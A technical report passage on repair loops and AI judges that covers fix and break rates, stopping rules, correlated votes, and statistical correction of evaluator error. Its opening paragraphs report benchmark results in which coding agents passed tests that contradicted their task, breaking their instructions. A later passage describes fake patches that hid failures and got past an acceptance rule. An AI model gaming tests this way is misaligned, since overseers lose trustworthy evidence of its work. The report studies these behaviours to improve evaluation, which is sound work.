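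To measure how often coding agents exploit tests, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025, *ImpossibleBench*) altered tests to contradict the written task and told the agents to follow the task. Any pass therefore meant that the agent had broken its instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set based on SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of a similar set of short programming problems. The models tested are more than a year old, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

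The design of the loop changed the results. On another SWE-bench set, letting agents try again after a failure raised the average rate of illegitimate passes from 33% to 38%. It also raised the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%. When agents could stop and flag a faulty task for a person, GPT-5's rate of illegitimate passes on the impossible set fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

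## When repair rounds damage correct answers

Repair rewrites the existing draft instead of generating a new one, so it can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Whether another round is worthwhile depends on how often repair fixes wrong drafts, how often it breaks correct ones, and how many drafts are already correct.

### Fixing and breaking

Let $f$ be the chance that a round of repair makes a wrong draft correct, and $b$ the chance that it makes a correct draft wrong. Suppose the loop repairs every draft, whatever the evaluator's verdict. If a share $p$ of the drafts is correct, the round breaks a share $pb$ and fixes a share $(1-p)f$, which leaves

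$$p_{\text{next}} = p(1-b) + (1-p)f$$

This is an improvement only if $(1-p)f$ is larger than $pb$, which means

$$p < \frac{f}{f+b}$$

Wu and colleagues base their account of repair loops on a calculation of the accuracy at which a round fixes as many drafts as it breaks. If repair fixes 30% of wrong drafts and breaks 10% of correct ones, that accuracy is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. A batch that is 90% correct falls to 84% after one round, because the round breaks 9 drafts in every 100 and fixes only 3. Two more rounds bring it to about 80% and then 78%. Over three rounds, a batch that starts at 50% climbs to 60%, 66% and about 70%. Both batches approach 75%, so the same repair step harms the first and helps the second.

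Two models tested by Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, show how much the starting point matters. Zhang had 29 open-weight models revise their own answers without any new information. Two of them fixed the same share of their wrong answers:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers fixed | 381 of 1,089 (35%) | 122 of 349 (35%) |
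| Correct answers broken | 44 of 230 (19%) | 159 of 2,921 (5%) |
| Level above which repair does harm | 65% | 87% |
| Accuracy before revision | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Accuracy after revision | 43.0% | 88.2% |

The larger model broke a much smaller share of its correct answers, but revision still lowered its accuracy because it had so many correct answers to break. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that repair helps only when $f$ is more than $p/(1-p)$ times $b$. That threshold is 3 times at 75% accuracy and 19 times at 95%, so a repair step that used to help may do harm after a team upgrades its generator.

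### How far a good evaluator protects correct drafts

Most loops repair only the drafts that the evaluator rejects. A correct draft is then at risk only if the evaluator wrongly rejects it, and a wrong draft can be fixed only if the evaluator catches it. With false acceptance rate $a$ and false rejection rate $r$, one round gives

$$p_{\text{next}} = p(1-rb) + (1-p)(1-a)f$$

and repair does harm when $p$ is above

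$$\frac{(1-a)f}{(1-a)f + rb}$$

This assumes that a rejected draft is as easy to fix or break as any other. The evaluator from the earlier worked example accepts 10% of wrong drafts and rejects 5% of correct ones. Using it to choose which drafts to repair raises the level from 75% to 98% and improves the batch that was 90% correct to 92%. An evaluator with a J of zero leaves the level at 75%.

A good evaluator can't make up for a very bad repair step, though. On MATH-500, Wu and colleagues used an evaluator that accepted 10.9% of wrong drafts and rejected 11.8% of correct ones, so its J was 0.77. (Another table in the paper lists J as 0.22, which doesn't fit these error rates.) But the repair step fixed only 2% of wrong drafts and broke 62% of correct ones. By the formula above, repairing only the rejected drafts would lower accuracy from 79.8% to about 74% in one round.

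In the experiment, five rounds of repair on every draft lowered accuracy to 15.0%. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, repairing every draft lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 9.7%, even though the evaluator had a J of 0.805. These results are weak evidence about the evaluators, because a loop that repairs every draft ignores their verdicts. A better test is a rule that used the GSM8K evaluator's verdicts to decide when to stop. Its accuracy was 66.3%, still below the 72.7% without repair.

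### Whether acceptance can rise while quality falls

Wu and colleagues warn that a loop's acceptance rate can keep rising while its drafts get worse, either because discrimination is low or because the evaluator's error rates drift. Low discrimination alone isn't enough. If the evaluator checks every current draft, the earlier formula for its acceptance rate simplifies to $a + Jp$. With fixed error rates and a positive J, this expected rate rises when $p$ rises and falls when $p$ falls. A low J only makes the movement smaller, and therefore easier for chance to hide. (The running total of tasks accepted so far is another matter, since it can never fall.)

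The acceptance rate can rise while accuracy falls only if the evaluator's error rates change as the drafts change. In the batch that fell from 90% to 84% correct, an evaluator that rejects 5% of correct drafts and accepts 20% of wrong ones would accept 87.5% of drafts before the revision and 83.0% after it. But if the rewritten drafts are more persuasive and the evaluator accepts 60% of the wrong ones, the acceptance rate rises to 89.4%, and the share of accepted drafts that are wrong rises from 2.3% to 10.7%.

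This kind of drift is plausible because repair rewrites a draft in answer to the evaluator's complaints. In the essay experiment described earlier, a judge's ratings stayed high while people's ratings fell. But the drift can also go the other way. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters checked and revised their own reasoning over several rounds. As the rounds went on, the models caught more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the correct ones. One likely reason is that the easily recognised correct answers had already left the loop, leaving those the model was prone to reject.

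Overall, the models fixed 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and broke 3.9% of the initially correct ones. Samanta and colleagues describe this as fixing more than it breaks, which is true of the rates. But at these rates, the models would break more answers than they fixed in any batch that started out more than about 73% correct.

### A rule for when to stop

The same reasoning works for a single draft if $p$ is the probability that it is correct. One more round of repair changes that probability, on average, by

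$$(1-p)f - pb$$

so a loop should stop as soon as $p$ reaches $f/(f+b)$. Wu and colleagues turn this into a procedure.

1. Start from the share of first drafts that were correct in a calibration sample.
2. Ask the judge for eight verdicts on the current draft.
3. Update the odds that the draft is correct. Each acceptance multiplies them by $(1-r)/a$ and each rejection by $r/(1-a)$.
4. If the resulting probability is at or above $f/(f+b)$, accept the draft. Otherwise repair it, work out the new starting probability from $f$ and $b$, and go back to step 2, for up to five repairs.

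The values of $f$ and $b$ come from at most 300 labelled pairs of drafts, before and after repair. The judge's error rates come from unlabelled drafts. A statistical method identifies one group of drafts that tends to get many votes and another that tends to get few, and treats the first as correct and the second as wrong. The rule accounts for only the next round, and it offers no statistical guarantee about the error among accepted drafts.

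### The main experiment

Qwen2.5-3B, a small three-billion-parameter model, wrote, judged and repaired solutions to 500 GSM8K problems. To make repair harmful, the researchers altered the numbers or conditions in the problem given to the repair step but showed the judge the original.

In one problem, the first draft correctly divided 150 minutes into 15 charges of 10 minutes each, for a total of $75, but the judge accepted it in only four of eight votes. The copy used for repair had 17 minutes instead of 10. The repaired draft gave $40, and the judge accepted that answer in six votes.

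| Policy | Correct at the end | Average repair rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| Stop when most votes accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Repair every draft once | 24.6% | 1 |
| Repair every draft five times | 11.6% | 5 |
| Stopping rule, estimated error rates | 72.2% | 0.72 |
| Stopping rule, true error rates | 69.4% | 0.89 |

The paper's main result is that the stopping rule scored 60.6 percentage points higher than five fixed repair rounds. But few designers would use that baseline, which rewrites correct answers five times from a faulty copy of the question. The rule scored 2.2 points higher than no repair, with a plausible range from −0.4 to +4.8, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the rule is better than not repairing.

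The rule also did slightly worse with the true error rates than with the estimated ones. The estimated false acceptance rate was 19 points too low, so the rule gave acceptances too much weight and repaired less often, which happened to help. With the true rates, a first draft with five votes out of eight has a 75% chance of being correct, and one with four has a 27% chance. The stopping level in this test was 29%, so on first drafts the rule makes the same decisions as a majority vote, which explains why those two rows are so close.

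### Where repair helped

With an unaltered prompt, by contrast, repair with the same small model fixed 42% of wrong drafts and broke only 2% of correct ones. Running five rounds on every draft raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%. The stopping rule reached 84.5%, so stopping early lost some of the benefit here.

If the rates had stayed constant, accuracy would have reached about 94% in five rounds. It stopped short because repair fixed 41.5% of wrong drafts in the first round but only 3.2% in the fifth, probably because the easy mistakes were fixed first. In the altered-prompt test, constant rates would have left accuracy near 29%, but it fell to 11.6%. An earlier paper, *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), treats the rates as constant across rounds and reports support for this in its own experiments. The results from Wu and colleagues suggest that teams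 shouldn't assume constant rates.

In another of their tests, a tight length limit cut off many of the first drafts, and only 45% were correct. Two rounds of repair completed them and raised accuracy to 87%. The researchers then suddenly began altering the problems, and accuracy fell to 12% by the sixth round. With the stopping rule, accuracy was 69.3%, below the 87% peak, because the rule relied on rates estimated from the first round, which could not reflect the later change.

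In the paper's eight main settings, accuracy fell steadily in six, improved in one and stayed flat in one. At least four of the six declines came from altered prompts, so the break rates in those six settings, from 62% to 94%, are a poor guide to ordinary repair. The closest everyday equivalent might be a coding agent working from an outdated specification. The generators were also small, with three to eight billion parameters.

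### When the judge's votes carry almost no information

With the stopping rule, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell to 22.3%, from 80.3% without repair. As a judge, the model accepted 39% of correct drafts and 36% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.03.

Correct and wrong drafts received nearly the same number of votes, so the statistical method could not separate them into two groups. It estimated a false rejection rate of 7.7%, when the true rate was 60.9%. The rule therefore treated the typical correct draft, which had about three votes out of eight, as almost certainly wrong and sent it to a repair step that broke 94% of correct drafts. More data didn't improve the estimate, which was 27% with 120 drafts and 7.7% with 300.

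For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose a fallback that needs no estimates. The loop keeps its first draft unless a later one beats it by at least five votes out of eight. A first draft with four or more votes is therefore never replaced, because a later draft would need at least nine. In the Llama test, the fallback finished at 79.3%, almost the same as no repair.

The fallback policy is cautious, which lowers its accuracy when repair helps. In the test where repair helped, it reached 81.0%, compared with 87.5% for five fixed rounds. In the main altered-prompt test, it reached 74.2%, better than the stopping rule. The researchers chose the margin of five votes by trying every value from zero to eight on the same seven settings they report, so the fallback's results may look somewhat better than they would on new tasks.

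### Why eight votes from one judge aren't eight pieces of evidence

The stopping rule multiplies the evidence from eight votes as if they were independent. But all eight come from the same judge model, given the same draft and instructions, and differ only in the random choice of words. If the judge misinterprets the problem, the same error will probably appear in most of the votes. A software test is the extreme case, because repeated runs on the same program normally give the same result.

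Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly such votes depend on each other. They asked each judge the same questions several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. On a difficult set of comparisons, the errors of repeated votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. By the formula Kohli used for panels, eight votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.05 independent votes. At 0.68 they are equivalent to 1.4, less than the 2.2 Kohli found for nine different models.

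The smallest Qwen3 judge was 46.3% accurate with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Each question had two options, so this judge did worse than a coin toss, and if its errors had been independent, voting would have lowered its accuracy. Predicting the accuracy of a panel of repeated votes is a better test of whether errors are independent. On the same comparisons, predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 points, while predictions that allowed for correlated errors were off by 0.8.

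Overcounting votes can make the stopping rule overestimate the chance that a draft is correct. In the main altered-prompt test, one acceptance multiplies the odds that a draft is correct by about 2.3, and eight independent acceptances would multiply them by about 680. If the eight votes provide only as much evidence as one, a draft that starts with a 70% chance of being correct has an 84% chance after eight acceptances, but the rule would calculate 99.9%.

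A single rejection lowers the probability that a draft is correct from 70% to 39%, still above the stopping level of 29%. So if eight votes carry only as much information as one, even a unanimously rejected draft is better left alone, although the rule calls for repairing it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that independence is an approximation. Their judges and tasks also differed from those of Yang and colleagues, so their judges' votes may have been less correlated.

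One of their figures suggests some dependence between the votes. When repair broke a correct draft in the main test, the broken draft received a majority of the eight votes 24% of the time. At the measured false acceptance rate of 36%, independent votes would have given a majority to only about 12% of wrong drafts. The higher rate could also arise if broken drafts are more convincing than other wrong ones.

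### Self-correction since 2023

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their answers without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in those questions often looked relevant, and the request to reconsider may have pushed the model towards one of them.

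Earlier papers had reported gains on the same kinds of question. Huang and colleagues traced those gains to how the papers decided when to stop revising: they checked each draft against the correct answer, so correct drafts were never revised. When Huang and colleagues used the same stopping rule, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%.

Reitich later worked out what the GPT-4 totals imply. Correct answers fell from 191 to 183 in the first round. Only nine answers had been wrong before that round, so it broke between 8 and 17 correct ones, depending on how many of the nine it fixed. To avoid a net loss at that starting accuracy, repair has to fix wrong answers at 21 times the rate at which it breaks correct ones.

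Newer models do better, especially on problems where they can check an answer directly. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five sets of models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, again without outside feedback. The fix and break rates below are calculated from their results.

| Model and task | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers broken | Accuracy before and after |
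|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | 74% | 0% | 75.6% → 93.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, hard reasoning, open answers | 9% | 0.5% | 80.9% → 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert exam, multiple choice | 16% | 27% | 34.2% → 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, hard reasoning, multiple choice | 20% | 38% | 35.0% → 34.5% |

In the logic task, the model had to choose true or false for each variable to make a formula true. It could check a proposed solution by substituting the values, and it changed no correct answers to wrong ones. On the expert exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed more than a quarter of its correct answers to wrong ones, but its score still rose slightly because only about a third of its original answers had been correct.

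Claude Haiku 4.5 also got worse at Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words. It replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns. A loop that changes nearly every draft isn't separating those that need repair from those that don't. A team can detect this without labels by counting how often revision changes the answer.

Revision also helped in *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), where models that solved reasoning problems by writing logic programs averaged 54.6% without revision and 78.0% with it.

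The results for open-weight models are more mixed. Zhang compared accuracy before and after one revision in 82 combinations of model and task, and it fell in 39. On the yes-or-no reading questions, it fell in 20 of 28. *MatSciBench* (2025) reports that five models without extended reasoning made 342 answers worse and 233 better on materials-science questions. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on the easy questions and 1.1% on the hard ones. This is consistent with the break-even calculation, since the models had more correct answers to break and fewer mistakes to fix on the easy questions.

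The damage also depends on the instruction and the material given to the repair step. Zhang gave 11 models five different revision instructions for the same reading answers. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording did the least harm, and when the wording pushed harder for a change, the models broke more answers than they fixed. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, and 100 when it also received supporting text written by another model.

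Zhang trained simple classifiers to predict which answers would benefit from revision, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the selected answers raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising only the selected answers left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records don't show that every classifier's test data was separate from the data used to tune it.

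## Measuring an evaluator before trusting it

Bad estimates of an evaluator's error rates can lead a loop to break correct drafts. The stopping rule for repair relied on unlabelled drafts and badly underestimated one judge's false rejection rate, so it sent correct drafts for revisions that broke them. A team can get much more accurate estimates by labelling drafts, if it chooses them well and labels enough of them.

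### An audit of the shop's loop

Suppose the online shop from the first section wants to keep merging accepted patches without anyone reading them. Its evaluator is now a test suite plus an AI judge, and a patch has to pass both.

The team first writes down that a correct patch resolves the complaint and doesn't change any charge that was already right. It also has to decide whether untidy code counts as wrong, since METR's maintainers rejected some patches for their style. Some complaints will be mistaken, and some runs will stop halfway. Luo and Gao at Meta put invalid and unfinished conversations in their own categories, so these don't automatically count as failures by the agent.

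Next, the team randomly samples drafts from all those the evaluator has judged, including early drafts it rejected and late drafts from long runs. A sample of only first drafts would miss any change in the error rates over successive revisions. The team therefore has to log every draft with its verdict and round number.

An engineer reads each patch in full and labels it without knowing the evaluator's verdict or which round the patch came from. Ren and Ahn at first cut costs by giving their AI evaluators only the beginning and end of long answers. Their audit found that the evaluators had typically received about 6% of the text of the longest reports. Judged on the shortened text, 90% of those reports seemed free of contradictions, but a check of 20 full reports found only one without any.

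Suppose the engineers label 400 patches, with these results:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the evaluator | 228 | 16 |
| Rejected by the evaluator | 12 | 144 |
| Total | 240 | 160 |

The false acceptance rate is 16/160, or 10%, and the false rejection rate is 12/240, or 5%. Each figure needs a range, because another 400 patches would give different counts. A common choice is the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate $\hat a$ among $n$ drafts is

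$$\frac{\hat a + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. It gives 6% to 16% for false acceptance and 3% to 9% for false rejection. If the shop moved to harder problems, where only 20% of drafts are correct, the range for false acceptance alone would put the error among accepted drafts anywhere from 21% to 40%. So even 400 labels leave a lot of doubt about what an acceptance is worth.

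### How many wrong drafts an audit needs

Correct drafts give no information about the false acceptance rate. If the true rate is $a$, an evaluator rejects all of $n$ independent wrong drafts with probability $(1-a)^n$. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest rate that a perfect score leaves plausible:

$$a_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Wrong drafts, none accepted | Highest plausible false acceptance rate | Drafts to label if 40% are wrong | Drafts to label if 5% are wrong |
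|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 50 | 400 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 150 | 1,200 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 750 | 6,000 |

An evaluator that rejects all 60 wrong drafts in an audit could still accept nearly one in twenty wrong drafts overall. The last column shows why the audit takes more work as the generator improves.

The calculation also assumes the drafts are independent, and several drafts for one complaint usually aren't. Suppose the 60 wrong drafts came from 12 complaints, five from each, and verdicts on the same complaint had a correlation of 0.5. The 60 drafts would be worth only 20 independent ones by the formula Kohli used for panels of judges, and a perfect score would rule out only rates above 14%. Sampling more complaints, with fewer drafts from each, makes better use of the labels.

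A team that can't label thousands of drafts may sample some kinds more heavily than others, but it then has to weight the results. Suppose the evaluator has accepted 610 drafts and rejected 390, and the team labels 100 of each. It finds 7 wrong drafts among the accepted ones and 92 among the rejected ones. Without weighting, the false acceptance rate is 7 out of 99, or 7%. This is too low because the team labelled about one in four rejected drafts but only about one in six accepted ones. Scaled up to the full 1,000, there are about 43 wrong accepted drafts and 359 wrong rejected ones, so the rate is about 11%.

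Samples of difficult cases are even less representative, and usually nobody knows the right weights. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) audited an automatic scorer that flagged unsupported claims in models' answers. For answers to one neutral prompt, 67% of the flags were right in a sample chosen to be hard, compared with 96% (23 out of 24) in a balanced sample. The hard sample is useful for finding faults but is a poor basis for estimating how often they occur.

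### Planted errors

A team that has too few wrong drafts can make its own. The shop's engineers could take correct patches and put the original mistake back, or delete a line from each. They could produce hundreds of wrong drafts this way and would know the right verdict on each in advance.

Ren and Ahn planted defects to test a release gate, a set of checks meant to block a new version of their business-analysis agent if it was worse than the old one. They blanked out answers, repeated users' requests and inserted unwanted sentences in the logs, then counted how often the gate detected the defects. It detected a rise of 3.2 percentage points in failed answers 80% of the time. But the share of users who repeated a request after a failure had to rise by 35.5 points before the gate detected it as often. Without this test, the team could have taken the lack of an alert on that measure as evidence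 that the new version was no worse.

Planted errors don't give the false acceptance rate for real drafts, though, because they may be easier or harder to spot. A deleted line may crash the program, while a generator's own mistakes tend to look reasonable. Errors designed to deceive can have the opposite effect. In a November 2026 survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, laboratories and factories, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, describe a benchmark of robot navigation bugs whose author wrote 11 fake patches that hid a failure without fixing it. The benchmark's acceptance rule passed all 11. A stricter statistical rule rejected four of them and none of five correct fixes. This proves that the gap exists, but a false acceptance rate of 100% on patches built to exploit it tells nobody how often an ordinary agent would get through. (The unpassable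 cases in Wahi's loop serve another purpose, which is to reveal leaked answers.)

### Correcting an acceptance rate

Once a team knows the two error rates, it can estimate how many drafts are correct in a large batch that nobody has labelled. The evaluator's acceptance rate follows the earlier formula, $q = a + Jp$. Solving for the share of correct drafts gives

$$p = \frac{q - a}{J}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose an evaluator accepts 80% of drafts, and an audit found that it accepts 95% of correct drafts and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Then $a$ is 0.30 and $J$ is 0.65, so the share of correct drafts is (0.80 − 0.30)/0.65, or 76.9%.

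The raw figure was only three points too high here because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. If 30% of the drafts were correct, the same evaluator would accept 49.5% of all drafts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw acceptance rate is too high when $p$ is below $a/(a+r)$ and too low when $p$ is above it. For this evaluator the crossover is 86%, so weak generators look much better than they are.

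Dividing by $J$ magnifies any mistake in the error rates. If the audit had put this evaluator's false acceptance rate two points too high or too low, the corrected share would still have been between 76% and 78%. The same mistake matters more for a judge like the average medical model in the study by Jin and colleagues, which accepts 81% of correct answers and 71% of wrong ones. If it accepts 75% of a new batch, the corrected share is 40%. That share would be 25% with a false acceptance rate of 73%, and 50% with a rate of 69%.

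Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate, which in this report's symbols is about

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{N} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_w} + p^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{m_c}\right]$$

for $N$ unlabelled drafts and a calibration sample of $m_w$ wrong and $m_c$ correct ones. Extra unlabelled drafts shrink only the first term, so the number of labels soon sets the limit.

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels are enough to estimate the share of correct drafts with a range less than 10 points wide. The example assumes that the evaluator accepts 30% of wrong drafts, 90% of correct ones, and 30% of the new drafts being judged. By the formula, this means that none of the new drafts is correct, so the range is cut off at zero. If half of them were correct, a range that narrow would require about 640 labels under the same variance formula.

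The formula also shows how to divide the labels between correct and wrong drafts. For the evaluator that accepts 80% of drafts, the most efficient calibration sample for estimating the share of correct drafts has about six wrong drafts for every ten correct ones. A team worried about false acceptances needs more wrong drafts. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with ten of each and using the results to plan the rest of the sample.

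### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to use the same labels is to measure the error in the judge's acceptance rate and subtract it. Suppose people label 200 drafts chosen at random and find 156 correct, or 78%, while the judge accepts 162 of them, or 81%, which is three points too high. If the judge accepts 80% of the unlabelled drafts, the corrected estimate is 77%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It doesn't require separate error rates or division by $J$.

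A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

$$\hat p = \bar y + \lambda\,(q_{\text{unlabelled}} - q_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of labelled drafts that people found correct, and the $q$ terms are the judge's acceptance rates on the two groups. In PPI++, the weight $\lambda$ is close to zero when the judge is uninformative, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction instead becomes very unstable when the judge is poor.

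*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, if the labelled and unlabelled drafts come from the same source.

That condition is easy to break because, as Lee and colleagues point out, teams often label drafts once and reuse the labels for months while the share of correct drafts changes. If the evaluator from the worked example keeps its error rates but only 30% of the new drafts are correct, it accepts 49.5% of all the new drafts. Subtracting the old three-point difference gives an estimate of about 46% correct. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0.495 − 0.30)/0.65 = 30%, the true share.

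A team with a fresh random sample of labels should use PPI++, while one that has to reuse old labels on easier or harder tasks should use Rogan-Gladen. But Rogan-Gladen depends on the judge's error rates staying the same, and harder tasks may well change them. If the judge is known to be worse at some kinds of draft, the team can estimate each kind separately, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes.

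### How many labels a judge can save

Labels from people already give an unbiased estimate of how many drafts are correct, so the judge has to earn its place by reducing the number required. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most it can save. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, and unlabelled verdicts are free and unlimited, each label is worth at most

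$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels used without a judge. For the evaluator in the worked example, $\rho^2$ is 0.47 and each label is worth 1.9. For a judge like the average medical model, each label is worth about 1.01.

They then prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half. Accuracy here means the share of the judge's verdicts, or of the model's answers, that are right. In that case, no unbiased method can save more than half of the labels, however many verdicts it uses. This situation is common because a newly released model is often better than any available judge.

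The limit can hold even for a very accurate judge. If 95% of a model's answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer is right 95% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information. In the paper's experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, the savings were mostly well below half. They exceeded half only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

Dorner and colleagues note that the limit doesn't apply when checking a task is much easier than doing it. An evaluator that can run a program or operate an application may therefore save more labels than one that only reads.

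Lee and colleagues compared the Rogan-Gladen correction with simply labelling a random sample. For seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, labelling alone was more precise for the same number of labels. The correction came closest with the strongest judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the correction was more precise even with the small GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. If the judge's two error rates are equal, the correction can be more precise than labelling alone only when $J$ is above about 0.71. When half of the drafts are correct, a judge with that $J$ would already let PPI++ halve the number of labels.

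### Comparing two versions

Teams often want to know whether one version of a prompt or model is better than another. If the evaluator's error rates are the same for both versions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by $J$, as in the first worked example. If the error rates differ between versions, the evaluator can also show a difference where none exists or reverse a real one.

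Crayton's scorer had an F1 score of 0.916 over six kinds of prompt, but the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38) for one prompt to 33.3% (7 of 21) for another. These samples are small, and a statistical test could not rule out equal rates. On 300 matched cases, the scorer measured 9.3 points more unsupported claims with one assertive prompt than with a neutral one. The difference was only 2.3 points according to the reference labels, with a range that included zero.

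For another pair of prompts, Crayton tried to correct the scorer's figures with 48 labelled answers per prompt. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with a range from −14.6 to +19.7, which was too wide to show which prompt was worse. The rate of wrong flags had to be estimated from the acceptable answers, and there were only 25 of these for one prompt and 28 for the other. Labelling the 300 matched cases directly gave a difference of 7.0 points, with a range from 2.1 to 11.8. The reference labels came from another AI model, so the study measures how much two automated checks disagree and cannot establish how accurate either one is.

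Changing the generator can affect a judge's $J$ more than changing the prompt does. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Gemma 4 31B judge two smaller models' answers to biology questions. Its $J$ was 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B. A second judge from another company had a similar gap, so a preference for its own model family doesn't explain the difference.

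Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The table shows what each method reported with Gemma 4 as the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Raw acceptance rates | −11.5 | −16.5 to −6.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −21.8 | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −6.6 | −64.1 to +34.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +13.7 | +4.2 to +22.4 |

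Using one set of error rates for both models nearly doubled the apparent difference between them, in the wrong direction, and gave a range that excluded the true difference. Only PPI++ gave the right winner, though it overstated that model's lead.

Fiedler recommends comparing $J$ across generators before sharing labels between them. This check would have exposed the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the judge's $J$ was similar for both models. The shared correction still produced a clear winner there, although the two models were almost equally accurate. A team that replaces its generator therefore needs new labels, even if an older audit looks reassuring.

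### A release gate with constant false alarms

A comparison can go wrong even when the evaluator is perfectly consistent. Ren and Ahn's release gate compares two versions on seven measures, such as the share of failed answers. To test it, they randomly split the users of a single version into two halves 4,000 times. Because both halves used the same version, any warning was a false alarm.

A standard test that treated each exchange with the agent as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. Checking seven independent measures would produce a false alarm in only about 28%. The rest came mainly from repeated use by the same people, because a few heavy users can shift a rate depending on which side of a split they land on. Ren and Ahn switched to a test that treats each user as a unit and set its thresholds on half of the splits. On the other half, it raised false alarms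 4.5% of the time.

The tradeoff was lower sensitivity. About 3.6% of exchanges failed in ordinary use, and the smallest rise the gate could reliably catch, 3.2 points, would nearly double that rate. Smaller regressions would often get through unless the agent had more users or the test ran longer. The gate had not yet been used to judge a real release.

### Errors in the labels

Human labellers make mistakes too, and when wrong drafts are rare, a few errors can badly distort the measured rate of false acceptances. Suppose 900 of 1,000 drafts are correct, and the evaluator accepts 95% of the correct drafts and 1% of the wrong ones. The labellers recognise all 100 wrong drafts but also label 2% of the correct ones, or 18 drafts, as wrong. The evaluator accepts about 17 of those 18 and one of the 100 that are actually wrong. The audit therefore reports 18 false acceptances among 118 drafts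 labelled wrong, or about 15%, when the true rate is 1%.

Having a second person check the 18 would fix this with little work. But a team that rechecks only the disagreements will make its evaluator look too good, because it corrects the labelling mistakes that count against the evaluator and leaves those that count in its favour, such as faults that both the labeller and the evaluator missed. The team should also recheck a random sample of the drafts on which the labeller and the evaluator agreed.

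At Meta, a stronger reviewer settles disagreements between the judge and the first reviewer. Top reviewers audit a sample of those decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them. Luo and Gao don't assume either side is right, so a disagreement may lead to a corrected label, a clearer guideline or a change to the judge. But when the judge and the first reviewer agree, their label stands, so an error they share can go uncorrected. Meta also reassigned reviewers more than 70 times based on tests with known answers.

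### Drift

Meta's judges had been in use for more than a year before their first audit. Their $J$ for detecting failures that were the agent's fault was −0.022, slightly worse than guessing. Measurements of individual parts had all looked acceptable, and the people working alongside the judges had been compensating for the problem. Later audits gave $J$ values of 0.22, 0.33 and 0.55, but the guidelines, reviewers and samples also changed, so these figures don't show how much the judges themselves improved.

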